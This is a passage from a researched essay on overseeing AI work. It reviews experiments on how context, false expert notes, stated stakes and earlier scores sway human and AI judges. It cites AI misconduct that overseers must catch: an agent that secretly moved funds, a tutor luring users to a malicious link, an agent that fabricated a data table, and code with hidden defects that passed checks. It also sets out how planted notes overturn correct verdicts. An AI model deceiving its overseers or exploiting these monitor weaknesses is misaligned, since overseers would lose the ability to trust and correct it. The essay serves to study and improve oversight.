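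A story like that shows why it is hard to compare armies that state their intent with armies that don't. Besides stating their intent in orders, the Prussians chose officers who could use their judgement, trained them to use it, and criticised them when they didn't. If an army that does all of this wins more often, the statement might have contributed little to its success.

The same difficulty can hide a real benefit. Ryan quotes the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who observed that in a full-scale war armies replace soldiers too quickly for shared habits to form. Such an army may rely heavily on written statements of intent because it has little else to rely on, and then perform badly because its soldiers are new. The statements could therefore be associated with the worst results even if they help a great deal.

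Secrecy, like Russia's before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, causes similar confusion. Soldiers who do not know that they are about to invade a country lack both a purpose and the time to prepare, study the route or pack what they need. Telling Russian soldiers the reason for the war on the morning it began would have solved only part of the problem.

A fairly inexpensive exercise could separate these causes. Researchers would repeat Shattuck's procedure in one army, with officers who had the same training, but remove the statement of purpose from a random half of the orders. Former battalion commanders who did not know which officers had received the statement would score each response twice, once for whether it matched what the commander expected and once for whether it stayed within his intent. If the statement doubled the rate of matches from 17% to 34%, the exercise would need about 100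 responses in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At two responses per officer and four officers per battalion, those 200 responses would require 25 battalions, compared with four in Shattuck's study.

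## Do overseers judge AI work better when they know more of the context?

Several experiments have studied people and AI models judging somebody else's work, as overseers do, but none varied whether the judges were told the purpose of the whole task. Some varied other things a judge might know, such as a user's circumstances or the meaning of an unfamiliar word. Others recorded the mistakes judges made when they saw only a piece of the work.

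### When the split loses the question

The earlier example of an AI agent that secretly moved funds comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, in which people and a model shared the subtasks of a larger question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, split each question into an average of 8.86 subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could comment on the others. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

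Xu and colleagues tried this only on the questions the model had been least confident about when working alone. The final test had 122 of these questions. The table shows how many each method got right, using the majority answer where several people responded.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | Model alone | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
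| Finding facts (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Puzzles and other reasoning (Big-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Deception by an AI (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Splitting the questions about stories into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over people working alone. But the model did equally well by itself and passed only 0.5% of these subtasks to people, so people contributed almost nothing to the gain.

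The 10-point rise on factual questions is better evidence that people and models can share the work, because people answered nearly half of the subtasks and the combination did better than either people or the model alone. One of these questions asked who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Someone can look up her birth year without knowing why anyone wants it, like Christiano's overseer who looks up the date of an event. However, the gain is only two questions out of 20, which could easily be luck.

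On the deception questions, participants had to say whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Xu and colleagues summarise the effect of splitting these questions into subtasks as a gain of zero points, but their detailed results show an accuracy of zero. By comparison, people alone judged nine of the 17 cases correctly, and the model alone 14.

In one case, an AI tutor gave a user gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away. Somebody could have answered all ten perfectly without considering what the tutor was trying to do. The model came closer to addressing deception in conversations where an assistant promoted a false claim. It checked the claim, but the two subtasks it gave to people were about sources and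 alternative motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

Poor judgement alone would not explain a score of zero out of 17 on a yes-or-no question. Random guessing would score zero about once in 131,000 attempts. Always answering "not suspicious" would probably have got a few right, since about a third of the conversations in the full deception sets were innocent. Many of the combined answers, like a summary of gardening tips, probably did not address the question at all.

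This result does not test the proposal to tell overseers the purpose, though supporters of the proposal might cite it. The participants knew the purpose of the whole task because they could see the original question next to the subtasks, even when the model had answered every subtask itself. But the purpose was missing from the subtasks. A participant who noticed the malicious link could have left a comment about it, but none of the subtasks was to judge the tutor, and the model wrote the final answer. The hospital's overseer would be in a similar position if she understood the danger to patients but could only mark "pass" or "fail" on a form.

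The 59 participants in this part of the experiment were also lay people recruited online. Xu and colleagues think lack of expertise explains much of the failure on graduate-level science. The fall there may look worse than it was, because the correct answer was always listed first and people working alone tended to choose the first option. Lack of expertise is a less plausible explanation for the deception cases. In a larger set of 60 conversations with AI tutors, some of which had hidden aims, lay people working alone judged 83% correctly and the model 82%.

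Xu and colleagues propose writing the purpose into the subtasks. The model would have to write a question for each part of a conversation about whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal, and include the step that decides the final answer in every split. This is the same idea as giving the hospital's overseer a question about what doctors could learn from the old records. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would give up most of the decomposition for this kind of task. They have not yet tested either idea.

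### Judging a piece without its surroundings

OpenAI had used decomposition on much longer material a few years earlier. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. They cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book.

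Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries at every level and chose the better one for its coverage, accuracy and coherence. They had to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. At the bottom of the tree, this was a passage from the book. Higher up, it was a set of summaries from the level below, which might already contain mistakes. A labeler who suspected one of those mistakes was still supposed to prefer the summary that reproduced it faithfully.

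Labelers who had read the entire book gave the final summaries significantly lower scores than any of the individual steps received. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising because the final summary contains the errors from every level. The best model earned six points out of seven for just over 5% of its summaries, but its average was well below that of human writers.

Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to judge each summary against the whole passage of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as a guide and checking the original text when something was contradictory or confusing. They thought this might have reduced the accumulated error. They did not try it, partly because their models could read only about 1,500 words at a time and partly because it would have made the labelers' work harder. Reading a whole book took a labeler more than 12 hours.

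The model did get some context, in the form of its own summaries of earlier parts of the book. In an early test, these summaries made it better at predicting what a human would write. Giving it the original text of the earlier parts worked less well, because the model did not have room for enough of it. That limit was specific to the models of the time, but the result is a small piece of evidence for choosing a short context carefully when an overseer cannot take in everything.

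One of the model's mistakes was to read a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal. A man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage with the request. A labeler who had read only the same passage would have had little reason to object.

Knowing the purpose would not have helped the labeler work out what he wanted. The labelers already knew that they were helping to summarise novels, but they lacked the rest of the chapter. At most, the purpose might have made a labeler more careful, because wrongly reporting a marriage proposal would mislead readers about the whole plot. The guidelines allowed a summary to mark doubtful statements with "[maybe]", so she could have preferred one that did. The hospital's overseer likewise needed the nurse to tell her what an empty allergy field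 meant.

Other losses depended more on the purpose. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, in which an early detail can matter much later. Under the guidelines, labelers were supposed to penalise summaries for including minor details. Suppose a summary of the second chapter mentions the butler's muddy boots, and in the last chapter the boots turn out to be the clue that solves the murder. A labeler who follows the local criterion will mark the summary down for including the boots, but one who knows that the book is a mystery may decide to keep odd details in case they matter.

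In the early stages of the project, labelers often judged all the opening passages of a book in one sitting, so they knew more of the story than the model did. Wu and colleagues regarded this as a complication. They did not compare these judgements with those of people who hadn't read the earlier passages, though the comparison would have been useful.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested judges who saw very little of the context. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim passed only if all of its steps did.

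The experiment covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. About half the claims were true, and answering "false" every time would have scored 51%. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. The method classified 69% of the claims correctly with a two-level argument and 65% with a one-level argument. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and three other rules gave 67%, 59% and 55%.

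Part of the difficulty came from requiring every step to pass. The two-level arguments had about four steps each. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, they will reject a sound four-step argument about a third of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁴ is 34%.

Missing context caused some of the other errors. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "brats", so a judge might reasonably conclude that they were teenagers. The full review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. Ought describes such cases with two probabilities:

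P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Here S is the claim, q is the quotation, and t is the full text of the review. The first expression means that the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given only the quotation. The second means that it is less than 10% likely to be true given the review as well. A judge who sees only the quotation can therefore reach the wrong answer even if they reason perfectly.

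But judges also missed faults that they had enough information to find. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. Judges could have seen this gap from the step alone. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic view of history. Ought looked closely at nine false claims that had passed and found that overlooking missing evidence had contributed to eight of them.

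It is therefore hard to say how much seeing more of the review would have helped the judges, because no group evaluated the same claims after reading all of it. Ought also discarded judgements from people who reported having already seen too much of an argument, because it wanted to test what judges could do without that knowledge.

### What judges do with added context

Other researchers have given judges extra information and measured what changed. People often ask AI models questions that leave out something important. For example, the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) filled such gaps by adding about nine follow-up questions, with invented answers, to each original question. A judge might learn that the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure before choosing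 the better of two models' responses.

In one version of the experiment, both the judges and the models received these details. In another, only the judges did. The second version is more useful here because it changed what the judges knew without changing the responses. The details also resemble a statement of purpose, since they describe who will use the answer and what that person needs from it.

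Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judges who voted with the majority. If two out of three judges prefer the same response, agreement is 67%. When only the judges received the details, agreement among AI judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on which pair of models they compared. Among people it rose by 3 to 5 points, but these increases were not statistically significant. When the models received the details too, agreement among people rose significantly for one of the three pairs of models, from 66% to 75%.

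When AI judges were given the details, their preferences also reversed for all three pairs of models, while the human judges' preferences did not reverse for any. For example, AI judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the details, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with them, although they were judging the same kind of response. All of these models date from 2024, so newer judges may react differently.

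Judges can agree more without judging better, because they may all accept the same wrong description of the user and choose the wrong response. The human judges who received the details also had to mark, one detail at a time, whether each response satisfied it. Working through this checklist could have caused some of the increase in agreement, and a good checklist might have the same effect without any description of the user.

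When judges had the details, they cited style, tone or length as the reason for their choice 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and relevance or correctness more often. This was one sign that they were paying attention to better things, which is roughly what someone would hope for from telling overseers the purpose. However, this only shows a change in the reasons judges wrote down, and GPT-4o sorted those reasons into categories.

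Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, were able to measure correctness as well. They asked 13 AI judges whether requests from users were safe under a written policy, and compared the verdicts with labels from professional annotators. Their main measure combines precision, the share of flagged requests that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe requests that the judge flags:

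F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that flags 80 requests, of which 60 are unsafe, has a precision of 0.75. If there are 100 unsafe requests in total, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

One set of 194 requests used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, which most of the judges had probably not encountered in training. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The benefit varied, and one model did slightly worse. A second set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of them written to require local knowledge. Explanations did not consistently help there, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms.

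The judges made much less use of the policy. Removing it changed their accuracy by no more than 0.02. Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. In the multilingual set, following the new policies would have changed more than 15% of the judges' verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

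Two further tests suggest that the judges understood the policies but relied on the idea of safety they had learned in training. Under an absurd policy in which only ball sports were unsafe, most of the judges classified every request correctly. The judges also adapted more than twice as well to the altered policies when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety.

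If the hospital's overseer were an AI model, these results would give some reason to expect it to use a fact such as "an empty allergy field means 'not asked'", because it could not have known this from training. Telling it that doctors must be able to treat patients safely might change nothing, because it would probably assume that about any hospital. A purpose that conflicted with the model's habits might also have little effect, for example if the model had learned that tidy databases have no empty fields. This resistance might be weaker than it was with safety policies, though, because developers train models heavily on what counts as a dangerous request and much less on what to do with empty fields.

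The hospital could check whether an AI overseer uses the purpose by giving it the same script with two purposes. In one version, doctors will prescribe from the new records. In the other, clerks will use them only to count patients by district, so losing the empty allergy fields does no harm. If the overseer knows what an empty field means and still gives the same verdict both times, it is probably ignoring the purpose.

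### When overseers know the task and still miss faults

A person who reads and understands the whole task can still approve bad work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to supervise a coding agent on six tasks. Everyone had a brief that listed all the requirements and could reopen it at any time.

In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect that broke one of the less obvious requirements or made the code fail on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it with their own examples, correct it themselves or question the agent.

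They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

It was clearly not enough for participants to know the task. The experiment cannot show how much that knowledge helped, because every group had the brief. It may also make oversight look easier than it would be at the hospital. Some of the defects broke requirements written in the brief, so participants could find them by checking the code against a list. The hospital's overseer would have to connect a general statement about patients with a detail that no list mentioned.

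More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A hospital that wants its overseers to catch more faults might therefore gain more by choosing people who know databases than by writing a better statement of purpose.

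Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. These figures do not prove that looking longer helps people find defects, since anyone who finds one then has to spend time fixing it.

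Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task but only 8% in a task about conflicts. A second overseer with the same brief would therefore help least where the first was most likely to fail. If two people worked independently, at least one would fix a billing defect about 94% of the time (1 − 0.25²), but a defect in the conflicts task only about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92²).

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback, and they fixed 18 of 35 after it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the feedback. But seeing more of the requirements cannot explain it, because participants already had a full brief for each of the first three tasks.

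A recent failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. When participants met a hidden defect immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. That last figure comes from just six people, and the order of the tasks could explain some of the difference, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If attention fades this quickly, explaining the purpose to overseers once, at the start of a long project, may achieve little. The hospital could instead put its question about what doctors might lose at the top of every review form.

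## Does context make overseers easier to mislead?

An overseer who reads more may also reach a worse verdict. In his security argument, Christiano treats everything an overseer reads as a possible means of attack, but he had no measurements to base this on. In 2026 several research groups tested AI judges by keeping the work under review the same, adding a little context, and counting how many verdicts changed.

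An overseer can be right to change her verdict when she is given more context. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid AI judge to keep its verdict when something irrelevant changes, such as the layout of an answer, and to change it when something relevant does. The purpose of a task is often relevant. If the hospital's overseer approves the script, then rejects it after reading about doctors and patients, she has become more accurate. To measure bias, researchers therefore have to add context that has no bearing on whether the work is good, as the four main experiments did.

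### A sentence about consequences

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges score a model more leniently when they know how their scores will affect it. They collected 1,520 answers to test questions and kept them the same throughout the judging. Some answers were good, some were polite refusals and some were openly harmful. The rest were borderline, such as an answer that described dangerous chemical reactions as general knowledge and left out the safety advice.

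Three AI judges marked every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 judgements in total. One set gave no context. Each of the other three added a sentence stating a different consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks came from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Without context, it marked 33.1% of one set of borderline answers unsafe, but adding the sentence about release to millions of users lowered that to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues had expected the sentence to make judges stricter. They suggest that training models to please people may also teach them to avoid conflict when a lot seems to depend on a verdict, but they did not test this.

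That figure is the most extreme of the 72 comparisons in the detailed tables for the two benchmarks. On another set of borderline answers, the same sentence made the same judge slightly stricter, raising its unsafe verdicts from 34.9% to 37.2%. Of the 72 shifts, 46 were towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 were zero. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but a simple average of the figures in those tables gives only 0.3 to 2.6. Some of the leniency corrected errors. One judge had wrongly marked 10% of a set of good answers as unsafe, and this fell to 7.3% with each of the three sentences.

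When DeepSeek-R1 acts as a judge, it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these texts for signs that the judge was thinking about consequences and found none. If that is right, a person who reads an overseer's reasoning might not notice that the stakes had influenced it. But they searched only for keywords, including ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". A judge discussing thousands of harmful requests would probably use those words sometimes, so a count of zero may mean the search did not work properly.

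The closest equivalent at the hospital would be telling the overseer that a rejection would delay the new system by a week. The experiment is a modest reason for the hospital not to mention the delay, especially in doubtful cases.

### A false verdict from an expert

Gupta's judges could only read, but those in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) could also check the work by running code, querying databases and opening files. The work came from AI agents that had changed databases, sorted files, researched questions on the web, worked in a computer terminal and repaired software.

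The experiment had three steps:

1. Each judge assessed a piece of work three times without any note, and the majority counted as its verdict.
2. It assessed the same work three more times with a note in its instructions. The note claimed that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.
3. The researchers compared both verdicts with the result of an automatic check.

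| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |

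Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so a hospital could not choose a robust overseer by its accuracy without the note. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned also varied a lot between kinds of work. It was 3% for Sonnet on software repairs but 77% for Qwen on databases, although the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts.

In a separate test, even a hesitant note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and kinds of work. Notes also misled judges into rejecting good work more easily than into accepting bad work, except in software repair. On database tasks, a false claim of failure overturned 61% of correct verdicts, while a false claim of success overturned 34%.

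Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts by what had gone wrong:

- In over-trust, the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion, and then gives the expert's verdict anyway. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database correctly, and then failed the work because the expert had.
- In hallucination, the judge invents a reason to agree. An agent had sorted nine files into the right folders, and the judge saw that they were there. It then decided, wrongly, that they were in a backup copy that did not count.
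- In under-investigation, the judge stops as soon as it finds something that fits the note. An agent had been asked to analyse the records of about 300,000 employees but had made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge looked at the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100. With a note claiming success, it never looked and gave 95.

Three people classified 97 of the overturned verdicts by majority vote and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. A panel of AI models classified a larger set and also found over-trust to be the most common cause, but it identified hallucination much too often. So most of these judges already had the right answer. Asking them to look harder might not help, since the two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. But the researchers did not control how long the judges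 took, so this may be because hard cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

### Asserting a fault and asking for a check

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note. They gave Sonnet 4.6 work that had failed and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which ones were present. Some notes asserted that the work contained the errors. Others only told the judge to check for them. The effect of a note is the share of the remaining boxes that the judge ticked because of it:

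effect = (m₁ − m₀) / (n − m₀)

where n is the number of kinds of error on the list, m₀ is how many the judge ticked without the note, and m₁ is how many it ticked with it. If the list has nine kinds of error and the judge ticks three without the note and six with it, the effect is 3/6, or 50%.

Asserting the errors in a note had an effect of 46% or 65%, depending on the sentence's grammar, while requesting a check had an effect of 22% or 24%. The effect was 80% when the assertion came from an expert, 54% when it came from an automatic checker and 38% when it came from another AI judge. Confident wording had almost three times the effect of wording that only raised a possibility. Naming a source without asserting anything had no more effect than irrelevant text of the same length.

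The experiment had no answer key for the individual errors, so some of the extra ticks may have been right. This matters most for the notes that asked for a check, because a judge that checks for an error may find a real one. Brown and colleagues also tested the wording on only one model.

The difference is still useful to anyone writing a briefing. An overseer who reads "The cleaned records are safe for doctors to use" could accept that claim about the work without checking it. "Check whether a doctor could lose any information" is a request to look, and "Doctors must be able to treat patients as safely as before" is a standard that the script may or may not meet. A statement of purpose can easily slip from a standard into a claim, for example by describing the migration as "removing fields that doctors do not need".

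The note's position also mattered. The same note had an effect of 77% in the judge's main instructions and 43% at the end of the record of the agent's work. A hospital would naturally put the purpose in the main instructions, where it would have more influence on the judge. That helps if the statement is sound but does harm if it is false.

### Why the remedies also removed corrections

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the note made a verdict worse or better.

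| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that cancels rejections without evidence | 16% | 29% |

The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right whenever the judge was wrong. A judge that learns to disregard the note will therefore keep its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. The warning, for example, reduced changes from correct to wrong verdicts and changes from wrong to correct verdicts by more than half each.

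Across the four judges, 29% of the lost corrections were luck, because the judge had given in to a note that happened to be right. Another 38% came from judges that reinterpreted evidence they already had. In the remaining 33%, the note led the judge to make a useful new check. For example, one AI agent had claimed that a director's published list of favourite films included a particular title. The web page was blocked, and the judge without the note assumed the claim was true. The judge with the note found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film was not on the list.

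A good remedy would keep those checks and prevent the judge from merely giving in. None of the four did this reliably, and they might do worse in practice, because the researchers designed at least two of them knowing what sort of note to expect. The lost corrections also matter more if earlier reviewers are usually right, in which case a blanket warning could do more harm than good.

### Earlier scores as anchors

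An overseer may also learn how an earlier version of the work scored. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied this with eight AI judges and 20 texts of fairly good quality. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more meant acceptance. Sometimes they were given no history, and sometimes the instructions described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that earlier score at random from values below 4.

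Across 185,271 valid judgements, seven of the eight judges gave lower average scores when they saw the history. Some of the drops were tiny, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.7 points. The share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's share fell by 14.

GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.0 with no history, 4.8 when told only that the text was a revision, and about 4.4 when shown an earlier score, almost regardless of what that score was. Anchoring usually means that a judgement moves towards a number someone has just seen, so an earlier score of 1 should have lowered the average more than a 3.9 did. The judge may instead have lowered its scores because it learned that the text had failed before. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number shown with it, and it did not test high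 earlier scores.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. A company had used an AI model to check whether marketing messages followed the rules, and people had supplied the correct labels for 441 of them. When GPT-4.1 rechecked these messages, it corrected 21.6% of the first model's mistakes if it saw only the message, but 11.3% if it also saw the mistaken label. The researchers also added false labels to messages the first model had got right. GPT-4.1 adopted the false label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without one.

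A warning to ignore the history prevented the loss of accuracy on those messages, but it did not reduce the drop in scores when tested on a summary. Asking the judge to reason step by step made that drop larger. Leaving out irrelevant history is the simplest protection.

Guidance about scores can also help. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), some AI reviews that had scored work too high or too low agreed with human scores after the model received score anchors, but others stayed wrong. The scores in Kapetanovic's main experiment were random, so they could only mislead.

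### Detailed records made overseers more suspicious

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five AI overseers an account of how the work had been done and found that they did not simply believe whatever they read, despite what the experiments above might suggest. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant to someone with several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the problem.

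Some overseers' instructions contained only the recommendation and the evidence. Others also included a record of the assistant's steps, which ranged from a short summary to a long account in which the assistant falsely claimed to have checked the requirement that the restaurant didn't meet.

Overseers caught more than 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, so detailed records did not seem to make them gullible. But when the reviews did not show which restaurant they were about, overseers rejected 39% of the good recommendations when they had no record and 60% when they had the most detailed one. The worst overseer, a Qwen model, went from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

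Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates an overseer's ability from its suspicion. Ability, written d′, and suspicion, written c, both come from two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of bad work the overseer rejects, and F is the share of good work it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. An overseer that rejects 84% of bad work and 16% of good work has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If it starts to reject 98% of bad work and 50% of good work, d′ is still 2, but c falls to −1. The overseer has become more willing to reject work but no better at telling good work from bad.

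This is roughly what happened. As the records became more detailed, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra rejections would be worthwhile only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting good work.

About 60% of the wrongful rejections included the complaint that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that complaint and made all the overseers less likely to reject good work. But the three non-Anthropic models still rejected more as the records grew longer, often because nothing confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement.

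These overseers may have resisted the false claim because they had been told in their instructions that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify what it said. The claim also came from the assistant under review, whereas Brown's note came from a supposedly independent expert. And the overseers could see the evidence, so the experiment doesn't establish that overseers can resist a false record when the fault is hidden. At the hospital, nothing the overseer could see showed what an empty allergy field meant.

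### A model that knew what its scores were for

None of these four experiments changed only whether an overseer knew the true purpose of the whole task. The closest test comes from finance and did not involve oversight. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to read transcripts of calls between large American companies and their investors, and to score the mood of each from −1 to 1. They added one sentence to half of the instructions, truthfully explaining that the scores would later help to predict stock returns.

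Cao and colleagues then calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and betting against the fifth with the lowest. For the period covered by the model's training data, the return was 1.55% with the extra sentence and 1.07% without it. For the months after the training data ended, the returns were nearly the same, at 2.27% with the sentence and 2.24% without it.

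Cao and colleagues conclude that the model drew on what it already knew about later stock prices. If knowing the purpose had helped it understand the calls, the advantage should have continued. In a stricter test of forecasting after the training data ended, the scores produced with knowledge of the purpose did worse than the others.

A true statement of purpose can therefore distort a measurement that should not depend on it. An overseer's local verdict is such a measurement, because whether the script followed its instructions does not depend on what doctors will do with the records. This is another reason to record the local verdict before revealing the purpose. Her second verdict, on whether the script is safe for patients, should depend on the purpose, so a change there would not be a distortion. She also has no memory of how the migration turned out, and a result from one small model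 scoring investor calls is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for her.

### How much applies to a statement of purpose

| What the judge learned | Study | Was it true? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes: what would happen to the model | Gupta and colleagues | No | Slightly more lenient on average |
| A verdict: an expert's opinion of the work | Brown and colleagues | Only when the judge was wrong | 11% to 38% of correct verdicts overturned |
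| History: an earlier score or label | Kapetanovic and colleagues | Random or wrong | Lower scores and fewer corrections |
| History: the steps behind the work | Chen and colleagues | Partly | More good work rejected |
| Purpose: how people would use the scores | Cao and colleagues | Yes | Scores moved towards the stated use |

Supporters of withholding are most likely to quote the 38% figure, but it applies least directly to a statement of purpose. The judge could agree with the expert's note and stop thinking because the note gave an answer. A purpose such as "Doctors must be able to treat patients safely" leaves the overseer to work out the answer about the script. Brown also found that a note with no assertion had no special effect, which suggests that a neutral statement of purpose would do much less damage.

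The findings about stakes are harder to set aside, because telling overseers the purpose usually tells them some of the stakes. An overseer who learns that doctors will prescribe from the records also learns that a mistake could kill someone. Gupta's sentences were about what would happen to the model under review, and they tended to make judges lenient. A sentence about patients might make judges stricter, but nobody has tested this in a comparable experiment.

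A statement of purpose can also include history. A manager might write that the migration must protect patients "after the problems with last month's scripts". That phrase is much like the low scores in Kapetanovic's experiment, because it shows the overseer that similar work has failed before. The hospital could remove the phrase and keep the standard without losing anything useful.

All of these experiments tested AI models, and none tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Human overseers might respond differently, though irrelevant context can mislead people too, as it does forensic examiners. The experiments are best read as evidence about what to keep out of a briefing. They do not measure how often a sound statement of purpose would mislead overseers.

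The hospital could measure that rate itself, using some scripts that are harmless whatever the purpose and others that are harmful only if doctors will use the records. An overseer that properly uses the stated purpose will reject more of the second kind but no more of the first. If it rejects more of both, the statement has only made it more suspicious.

### When every overseer reads the same statement

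If a hospital gives all 31 overseers the same two sentences and those sentences are wrong, all the overseers may make the same mistake at once. This risk differs from that of an overseer's own occasional mistake, which another overseer may catch.

For example, if an AI team said that the hospital wants a compact database with no redundant fields, it could mislead both the overseer of the script and the overseer of the screens. The overseer of the screens might approve showing "none known" by default because it avoids storing a separate answer for every patient, and the two approvals would seem to support each other.

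Adding overseers does not solve this. Suppose each overseer independently misses a certain fault 30% of the time when the statement is sound, but all of them miss it when the statement is misleading, which happens in 5% of projects. When the statement is sound, two overseers both miss the fault 9% of the time, and ten almost never all miss it. Across all projects, the fault gets past two overseers in 0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05, or about 14%, and past ten in about 5%. Adding more overseers cannot bring the rate below 5%.

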